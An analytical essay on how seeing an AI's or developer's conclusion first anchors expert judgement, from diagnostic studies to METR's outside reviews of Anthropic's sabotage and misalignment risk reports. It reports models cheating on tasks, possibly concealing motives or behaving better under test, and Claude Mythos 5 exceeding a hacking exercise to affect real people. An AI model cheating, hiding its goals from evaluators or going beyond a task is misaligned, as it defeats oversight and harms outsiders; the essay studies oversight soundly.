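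In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants' attitudes to AI, measured at least a week earlier, predicted their performance better than demographic characteristics did. Sceptics caught more of the wrong suggestions than people who liked automation. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

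People in the same experiment also corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra work. A review form would create the same incentive if it made experts justify disagreeing with a recommendation but not agreeing with it.

### Radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output

Fogliato and colleagues ran one of the first experiments to vary whether working specialists saw an AI's output before or after making their own judgement. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven worked in the recommendation-first order, with the AI's output next to the image from the start. The other eight worked in the judgement-first order, entering a provisional diagnosis before the output appeared, and could then revise it. The correct answer for each finding was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists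 who had examined the same image.

| | Recommendation first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement between radiologists (0 is chance, 1 is complete) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

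The radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly differed. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because only 7% of the findings were present and someone who reported none would have been right 93% of the time.

The tool's display allows a sharper test because it put a red triangle beside any finding the AI rated at 60% or more. Findings just above and just below that line were similar except for the triangle. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings rated at 55% to 59% and 48% of those rated at 60% to 65%. Among radiologists who judged first, the figures were 25% and 40%. This second group hardly ever changed a diagnosis after seeing the triangles, so most of its 15-point increase probably came from the findings themselves being easier to see. The increase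 was 13 points larger among radiologists who saw the output from the start, which is a reasonable estimate of the early triangle's effect.

Most of this effect came from non-critical findings, meaning those that did not threaten the animal's life. Radiologists reported 76% of the flagged non-critical findings when they saw the flag from the start and 65% when they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have looked more carefully for themselves when a mistake could be dangerous, but the researchers thought of this comparison only after seeing the results.

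One drawback of judging first was that the eight radiologists who did so made little use of the AI's output. After seeing it, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They found the output useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less inclined to ask a colleague about findings that the AI had not flagged (6% of such findings, compared with 11%). The extra step did not take noticeably longer, perhaps because they spent so little time on the AI's output. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

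With 19 participants, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Earlier experiments with laypeople had conflicting results. One found that people who made their own judgement before seeing the advice relied less on wrong advice. Another, in which people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, found that the order had no effect.

### More accurate alone, less accurate as a panel

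Taken at face value, the radiologists' results favour showing a lone reader the AI's output first. On clear-cut findings, seeing the output first raised accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. Judging before seeing it would therefore be better only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time.

The answer changes if nine such radiologists vote on each finding. Suppose their errors are unrelated once we know whether the AI was right. When the AI is right, the majority is almost certain to be right whether the radiologists judge before or after seeing its output. When the AI is wrong, the majority is right 77% of the time if they saw its output first and 84% if they judged first. Judging first is then better unless the AI is wrong on fewer than about one finding in a thousand.

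The experiment was too small to support those exact figures, and real radiologists often find the same images hard. But the reversal has the same cause as in the earlier arithmetic. Voting already corrects most individual slips, but a panel still needs each member to notice when the AI is wrong, and seeing its recommendation first makes them less able to do so.

### Why judging first does not guarantee good use of the advice

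The radiologists' reluctance to revise is common. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted someone's first answer, the person adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. People mostly kept their first answers and were not much more likely to accept good advice than bad.

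Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's output breaks the tie if they disagree. They simulated it using answers that people in the datasets had given without AI. On average, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

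The gain came from disagreements, which made up about a third of cases. The AI was right in roughly 62% of them. People who had the AI's advice and the final say ended up right in about 52%, and a second person's tiebreaking vote was right in about 62%. On these averages, the tiebreaker did no better than always accepting the AI's answer.

When the AI was wrong, the procedure scored about 12 points below people who had the AI's advice. The tiebreakers backed the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. They had never seen its output, so they were probably misled by the same features of the hard cases, like doctors who all rely on one misleading pregnancy test. Hiding an AI's answer from people prevents one source of shared error, but it doesn't make their errors unrelated to the AI's.

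So the better procedure depends on whether the human's job is to be right as often as possible or to catch the AI's rare mistakes. Stubbornness makes experts reject good advice, which lowers their overall accuracy, but it also preserved four in five of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

Many comparisons obscure this choice by leaving out the AI's own score. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a study of melanoma diagnosis in which AI support made clinicians 8.4 points more accurate than they were unaided. They were still 2.1 points less accurate than the AI alone, or 3.3 points less when the AI also explained its answers. If the AI is already more accurate, a human reviewer mainly adds a chance of catching its errors, and seeing the AI's answer first reduces that chance.

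### Clinicians who were willing to revise

A trial with an AI chatbot had a different result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American clinicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for diagnosis. In one group, 27 clinicians could use the AI from the start. In the other, 43 first wrote their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then pasted them into the AI with the case and chose whether to revise. Doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

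| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the AI-second clinicians' score on their own first answers, before they consulted the AI. The rise from 75% to 82% is therefore a change in the same clinicians' scores, and some of it may come simply from looking at the case again.

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The trial is therefore weak evidence that order makes no difference. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would affect a patient most directly. That difference was significant, though its confidence interval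 ran from 1 to 16 points.

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these clinicians often changed their minds. After consulting the AI, the AI-second group improved its score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. Several features of the trial may explain the difference. The AI listed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis, whereas the radiologists saw only percentages and triangles. The clinicians had to decide explicitly whether to keep or revise each answer. They also had more to gain, since the AI scored 12 points higher than their first answers.

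This fits the earlier finding that Delphi panellists improved most when they received reasons without averages. It also suggests that experts who make their own judgement first can still benefit from good advice, as long as it comes with something they can check.

### When the AI receives the expert's answer first

The judgement-first order unexpectedly affected the AI's analyses. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering what the clinician had written. During the sessions, they noticed that these analyses often resembled the clinicians' answers, so they checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each group.

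When the clinician had gone first, 14 of the AI's 29 analyses (48%) contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses. When the researchers instead matched clinicians' answers with analyses the AI had produced from the case alone, 1 of 29 (3%) did. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covers only two of the six written cases, and the researchers decided to look for this overlap only after seeing the transcripts, but the difference in diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

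An expert can record a judgement before seeing the AI's and still not get an independent opinion, if the AI has read the expert's judgement. Suppose that an AI working from the case alone would list the clinician's diagnosis 80% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Its agreement would multiply the odds that the diagnosis is correct by 4. If reading the clinician's answer raises those figures to 95% and 65%, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. The clinician may be equally reassured in both cases, because the agreement looks the same.

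The follow-up study *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models, in 21 configurations, on 61 difficult cases from a medical journal, with and without a clinician's opinion. The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's list 65.8% of the time when the models had not seen the clinician's opinion, and 93.5% of the time when they had. For cases from the earlier trial, rerun with a single model, the rate rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

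Seeing an expert's list of diagnoses made every configuration more likely to include the correct one, by 20.4 percentage points on average. However, the expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, so the models may simply have copied it. When a clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Configurations that did more reasoning before answering were generally harder to mislead, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

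An organisation can also avoid the problem by running the AI on the case in a separate session without the expert's answer. The clinicians in the trial protected their own judgement by answering first, but they pasted their answer into the same conversation as the case, where it could influence the AI's recommendation.

### Hurried experts and early summaries

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. This is hard to judge by eye, and their estimates vary a lot. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds for half of the images.

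The researchers then predicted each final estimate from the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights that predicted best were 0.55 for the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. Without time pressure, the weights were 0.57 and 0.41. Under time pressure, they were 0.50 and 0.48, so hurried experts relied on the AI almost as much as on themselves.

These weights resemble the weight of advice, but they probably overstate the AI's influence. People who estimate the same image twice give different answers even without advice, and a second look may bring them closer to the truth. Since the AI's estimates were often close to the truth, some of that improvement would look like the AI's influence. The experiment had no third round without AI, which would have separated the effect of a second look from the AI's influence. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates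 when these were poor, which a second look alone would not explain.

The AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI's help worsened decisions that depend on a threshold. Below about 25% tumour cells, a sample may contain too little tumour DNA for a standard genetic test. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38.

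Those 38 cases are the study's measure of automation bias, a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make them more common, but it raised their average error from 19 to 28 points. Experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI. In the running example, a recommendation could likewise reduce the experts' average error and still push more of them to the wrong side of the official's 5% threshold.

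Many people now see an AI's conclusion first, in a summary placed above the material it summarises. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 American adults four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews. The researchers had written a positive and a negative version of every summary, so its slant did not depend on the product. A summary shown before the reviews moved people's ratings about 0.9 points in its direction on a five-point scale, and one shown after moved them about 0.4 points. The reviews influenced ratings about as much whether they came before or after the summary.

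Some of that difference is sensible, because people learn less from a summary once they have read the reviews. But the participants also misjudged how much the summary affected them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had influenced them more than the reviews in about 28%.

The effect of position can be small. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed mock search results about disputed health topics to 2,004 people. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, but its position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

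### Two ways to add AI to breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, forming a small panel for each patient. Two large studies have added AI to this process in different ways.

In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, an AI system gives each mammogram a risk score that determines whether one or two radiologists read it. The radiologists see the score and any marks on suspicious areas while they are reading, so they have the AI's assessment before they reach their own.

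Germany's PRAIM study showed radiologists some AI outputs before they judged a mammogram and others only afterwards. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI gave an output only when it was confident that a mammogram was normal or that it was suspicious. It labelled the normal ones in advance. For the suspicious ones, an alert called the safety net appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the mammogram unsuspicious, and prompted them to look again.

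The safety net lets radiologists form their own view of the cases where a missed cancer is most likely, and interrupts them only if that view conflicts with the AI's assessment. This avoids one complaint of the veterinary radiologists who judged first, that they had to go back over finished work even when there was nothing to reconsider. But a radiologist who knows that an alert will follow a mistake may look less carefully the first time. The AI's "normal" labels also still come first, so if the AI wrongly labels a cancer as normal, both radiologists may see that label before reading, and no alert will follow.

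PRAIM covered 463,094 women. *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*, a review of the field, reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 among the 260,739 women whose mammograms were read with AI, 17.6% more than in the control group. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. MASAI also found more cancers with AI than without. But both studies compared AI with no AI, so they don't show whether it is better for radiologists to see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own judgement.

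### How suggested labels inflate a model's measured accuracy

Shared advice causes a different problem when the experts' answers are the standard for judging the adviser. Researchers often measure an AI model's accuracy by comparing its labels, such as the topics of a conversation, with those of human annotators. To save time, some researchers show annotators the model's labels and ask for corrections, so the standard depends partly on the labels it is meant to test.

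*The LLM Effect* (2024) measured how seeing a model's suggestions affects expert annotators. Their labels agreed with the model's 43.9% of the time on average when they worked alone, and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Although the model was unchanged, its precision (the share of its labels that the annotators also chose) and recall (the share of the annotators' labels that it also produced) were significantly higher when measured against the labels made with suggestions, at 71.4% and 79.5%.

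The rise in agreement can't count as evidence that the model is good, because it would look the same if the annotators had simply accepted whatever seemed plausible. On subjective questions, nobody can rule out that the suggestions reminded the annotators of topics they had overlooked, in which case the second set of labels might be the better one.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community discussions about health and local politics. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Suggestions from a model significantly changed the resulting labels and inflated the model's measured performance. The vote could not filter out this influence because all five workers had seen the suggestions. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster.

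The usual check on corrected machine labels is whether the annotators agree. Beck and colleagues point out that this can overestimate quality when all the annotators have seen the same suggestions. Errors in these labels tend to follow a pattern, unlike the scattered errors people tend to make unaided, so a vote among annotators doesn't remove them and the agreement check doesn't detect them.

The inflation can also hide differences between models. Suppose one model agrees with unaided annotators on 60% of items and a better model on 70%. If annotators who see a model's labels accept half of those they would otherwise have rejected, the scores become 80% and 85%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If researchers score both models on labels that annotators made with the weaker model's suggestions, the better model's correct labels count as errors wherever the annotators accepted the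 weaker model's mistakes.

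## How outside reviewers of AI models learn the developer's conclusion

Some AI developers publish risk reports, which assess the dangers their own models pose, and let outsiders review the reports. Readers treat the outside reviewer's verdict as a check on the developer's, much as researchers use human labels to check a model's labels. The check is weaker if the reviewer sees the developer's verdict before forming their own.

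The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's record of these reviews is unusually detailed and usually lists what Anthropic shared and when. Each time, the reviewers read Anthropic's conclusion before writing their own.

### Who saw what in 2025

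In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that this risk was very low but not negligible for the company's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

According to an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a few METR staff commented informally on early drafts of Anthropic's report before the official review. That review began on August 20, when Anthropic sent a draft to a small team at METR. Soon afterwards, the team received a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR's reviewers had therefore seen two assessments from Anthropic before they wrote their own. Anthropic also let them talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator,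 about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, which METR calls an assurance checklist. Some were facts that only Anthropic could know, such as whether it had trained the model's written reasoning to please human readers. Others were closer to conclusions, such as whether Anthropic knew of any reason to think the model's test results would be particularly misleading. Reviewers need the facts, but the conclusions could further anchor their judgement.

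Over the next two months, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review, each in response to the other. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the final 12 were new, so more than 11 of the earlier issues had been removed. These counts don't show who persuaded whom. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in its report but had answered others in conversation, and a reviewer who drops an objection after talking to the developer may have learned something or may have given in.

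At least one exchange clearly produced new information. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Goldman's non-discriminating reflector would not have asked for those details. METR still depended on Anthropic for the answer, but its questioning made an error more likely to come out.

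The process also included a little blinding. After seeing the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, to check whether their accounts matched the company's. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time METR finished the review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's.

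One interview offers little protection against an inaccurate checklist. Suppose the checklist contained a serious error and any one employee had a 30% chance of contradicting it. An interview in which the employee didn't contradict the checklist would then multiply the odds that it was accurate by 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Ten such interviews would multiply the odds by about 35, if the employees would notice the error independently. METR had also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the checklist answers so that they could object to mistakes. That is a sensible safeguard, but employees who read the answers can no longer be interviewed blind.

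### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the evidence

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 was very low. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad motives without writing them down. If so, Anthropic's tests would probably have missed them. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence but did not change its conclusion.

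The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on February 11, shared a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. By March 4, METR had again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it thought that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and that the report contained little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

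METR was much more critical in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with this conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

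*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 claim that the risk from its models' misalignment (having goals their developer did not intend) was low. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

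| METR's review | Models | What the reviewers had | Anthropic's rating | METR's verdict on that rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Draft report, internal review, written and spoken answers | Very low, not negligible | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Very low, not negligible | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Report, an internal review, other private evidence | Very low | Agreed, but on outside evidence |
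| October 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model | Internal version of the report | Low | Agreed as a best guess |

METR also rated the individual claims behind some of these conclusions, and recorded no disagreement with any of them. In 2025, it agreed with 14 of 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. In the March 2026 review, it agreed with 9 of 15, mostly agreed with 5 and was uncertain about an important one, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. In May, it agreed with four of five claims and was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to make the risk low.

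### An anchor in the developer's own evidence

The evidence METR criticised in May came mainly from a survey that asked 16 Anthropic employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was that the chance was below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they could still have thought the chance was 40%.

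The survey's wording also hinted at the expected result. A line at the top described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing would anchor employees towards understating what the model could do.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one missing answer. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change their mind, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

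But following up only with people who gave the worrying answer biases the result even if every conversation is fair. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question or had second thoughts, but nobody asked them. The appraisers who reweighted comparable sales mainly when the average fell short of the contract price made a similar one-sided correction.

An outside reviewer who reads the survey results is exposed to the company's expectation twice, through the report's conclusion and through the employees' answers. Hiding the conclusion from the reviewer would not remove the expectation from the survey. METR found this problem because it had asked for the survey questions as well as the results.

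### What the agreement can and can't tell us

If Anthropic was right each time, a competent and fully independent reviewer would have agreed with its conclusions and might still have found the written arguments weak. But an anchored reviewer could produce the same combination of agreement and criticism. Someone who starts from "very low" and adjusts too little might find one flaw after another, lower their confidence slightly each time, and never reach "moderate".

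METR's choice of words also fits both explanations. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. METR had agreed with "very low" in March and agreed with "low" in October. The risk may really have risen, or METR may have followed Anthropic's scale. Neither may have happened, and the wording may only reflect the review's format. METR's tables have a column for agreement with each claim, and a reviewer asked whether a claim is right will naturally answer in the claim's terms. Reviewing a stated rating begins, much like an anchoring experiment, with a comparison to a given value.

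Several details count against the idea that METR simply deferred to Anthropic. In the March review, METR used its own results. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model, Opus 4.5, in 5, though it had not checked the two in exactly the same way. METR also responded sensibly when Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the new model's ability to do suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It worried slightly less about that ability, but it also worried slightly more that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors, which a reviewer who merely wanted to agree would not have done.

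METR said that it would probably have disagreed in May on the report's evidence alone. That statement is also useful, especially as Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But METR was judging what it would have thought in a situation that never arose, and Koehler and Beauregard's students were bad at estimating what they would have said without seeing someone else's guess. Setting aside a known piece of evidence is probably easier than setting aside a number, but nobody has checked how well METR's reviewers do it.

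A sealed rating would have separated the explanations better. Suppose that, before opening Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR had used its own tests and public information to estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 1%. If its estimate after reading the report was still 1%, it would have reached its view independently. Now suppose that its sealed estimate was 3%, that Anthropic's report implied 0.5%, and that METR finished at 1%. It would have moved 80% of the way to Anthropic's figure. In both cases METR could have published exactly the same review, agreeing that the risk was very low. (These numbers are invented. METR's published verdicts are in words, which would make the movement hard to measure even with a sealed rating.)

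Moving 80% of the way to the developer's estimate would not prove that METR was biased, because a risk report contains evidence as well as a conclusion. But officials would need the earlier estimate to know that METR had moved from 3% to 1% and to ask which evidence justified the change.

METR partly did this in 2026. It kept two versions of each of its March and May reviews, one of the original report and one that accounts for Anthropic's revisions, and it recommends that readers use the earlier version. In the March update, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already resolved (METR, 2026). In May it removed one significant issue and one minor one. Comparing the versions shows how much each review changed after Anthropic revised its report, but it can't show how reading Anthropic's conclusion affected METR's judgement, because METR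 had already read it and exchanged messages with Anthropic before writing the earlier versions.

Reading Anthropic's report may well have made METR's judgement more accurate, since the earlier arithmetic suggests that a lone expert usually gains from a reasonably good recommendation. But a reader is worse off if they count Anthropic's report, its internal review and METR's review as three separate opinions. Anthropic published all three on the same day in October 2025 and described METR's as independent. METR's review was independent in that METR was a separate organisation and could disagree, but its errors were not independent of Anthropic's.

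### Reviews that start from the model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's own assessment from those that apply independent methods. This distinction helps explain why METR's reviewers saw the conclusion so early. Reviewers need to know a conclusion to check whether it follows from the evidence, but not to run different tests on the same model.

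Confirmation works well for finding gaps in an argument, such as the missing survey answer, but less well for finding dangers the developer never considered. Audits that check management's model piece by piece have the same weakness. METR's reviews of risk reports are mainly confirmation, although the March and May reviews also drew on METR's own tests.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to an independent review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would start operating without permission. METR studied the agents' means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It tested the companies' internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and examined private information about how the companies controlled them. It then reached its own conclusion about the risk rather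 than reviewing someone else's. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that the wider access had let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on February 11, 2026, and its assessment of the companies ran from February 16 to March 16. So while METR was forming its own view of Anthropic, some of its staff had already read that the company considered the risk from its newest model very low. Anthropic had shared the report with only a small team at METR, which would limit the report's effect on the assessment if different people worked on the two projects.

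The companies also controlled much of the process. The terms let a company withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. If companies with alarming results are more likely to withdraw, the published results will look too reassuring. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have alarming results and 10 of those 20 withdraw. Of the 90 companies left, 10 would have alarming results, which is 11% instead of 20%.

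Redaction was another limit. According to METR's posts, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence to release. METR wrote that it had marked every place where redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers could see where those gaps were but could not assess what was in them. Since the companies were free to refuse, a reviewer who wanted to be invited back had a reason to be agreeable, as an appraiser does with a regular client.

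### When deeper access produced a disagreement

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent several months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used the investigation to review another section of the August risk report, which gives a rare comparison. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

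The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings of METR's investigation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had internal test scores, records of computing use, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

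Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, this informal expectation is the closest thing in the record to a prior rating. The reviewers changed their minds after seeing the underlying data and ended up less reassuring than the developer about the threshold, which would not normally happen if they were anchored to the developer's conclusion. However, a remembered expectation is much weaker evidence than a written one, and the data still came from Anthropic.

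Differences in access may not explain the disagreement, since the October review covered misalignment, the November review covered research automation, and Anthropic may have had a weaker case on one than on the other. But the October reviewers, who had only the internal report, accepted its rating as their best guess, while the November reviewers, who had the underlying measurements, questioned how Anthropic had applied its own threshold.

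Anthropic did not adopt METR's view. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that the company decided a few days later that its next model had not crossed the threshold either. An outside reviewer may reach an independent conclusion without affecting the developer's decision.

The public can't easily judge who was right. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. An official who reads the public version therefore has a conclusion from a credible source and only part of the evidence for it, much as METR did in October.

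### Before release or after it

All four reviews in the table came after the public had access to the models, except that the August 2026 report also covered an unreleased model Anthropic was already using internally. For such a model, the relevant date is when employees start giving it access to the company's systems, which may be long before any release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's own review before internal use, but METR's review came after that use had begun.

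Outside reviewers can be more independent after a model's release, because they can use evidence that the developer did not select, and nothing comparable is available before release. By March 2026, many people outside Anthropic had used Opus 4.6, and their experience provided evidence of this kind. By May, METR was relying on such evidence to accept a conclusion that the report had failed to support.

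A review conducted after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it, and the release gives the reviewer another clue to the developer's opinion. Even if METR's staff had never opened the sabotage report, they would have known from the release that Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 safe enough to sell.

METR tests some models before release. *The perilous state of frontier AI* lists METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, as predeployment. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for any of this work, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

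These evaluations use METR's own tasks, so the developer's rating can't change the results, but it can still affect how the evaluators interpret them. Before evaluating GPT-5, METR used a checklist similar to the one it later sent to Anthropic. Developers may also influence the wording of METR's summaries. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation, and that METR approved the final text.

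METR now favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over reviewing a single model on its release. This would cover internal models sooner and separate the reviewer's timetable from the developer's launch. But regular assessments could be harder to keep independent, because each would start from what the company and the reviewer concluded last time.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, with company hardware and a place to work (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, which is an improvement on the terms of the four earlier reviews. In 2025, METR understood that Anthropic would check its text only for confidential information. In all three of the 2026 reviews in the table, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, but it did not use that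 right, and METR reported no change to its conclusions.

Embedded reviewers can look for evidence that nobody thought to put in a report. But they also work alongside people who already have an opinion about the answer, and it would be difficult to say when they first learned that opinion. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

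All of this remains voluntary. In its 2026 safety policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside reviews, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

### What government testers see first

Governments generally don't publish whether, before starting, their testers saw the developer's risk rating, its own results on similar tests, or a draft of the document it plans to release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers, and an American counterpart does similar work. Both run their own tests, so they depend less on a developer's report than a reviewer who only reads it.

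In a 2026 case, the outside reviewer published its findings before the developer did. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic had switched off the model's usual safeguards for the test, and AISI had deliberately left the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23, the same day as an independent report on the incident.

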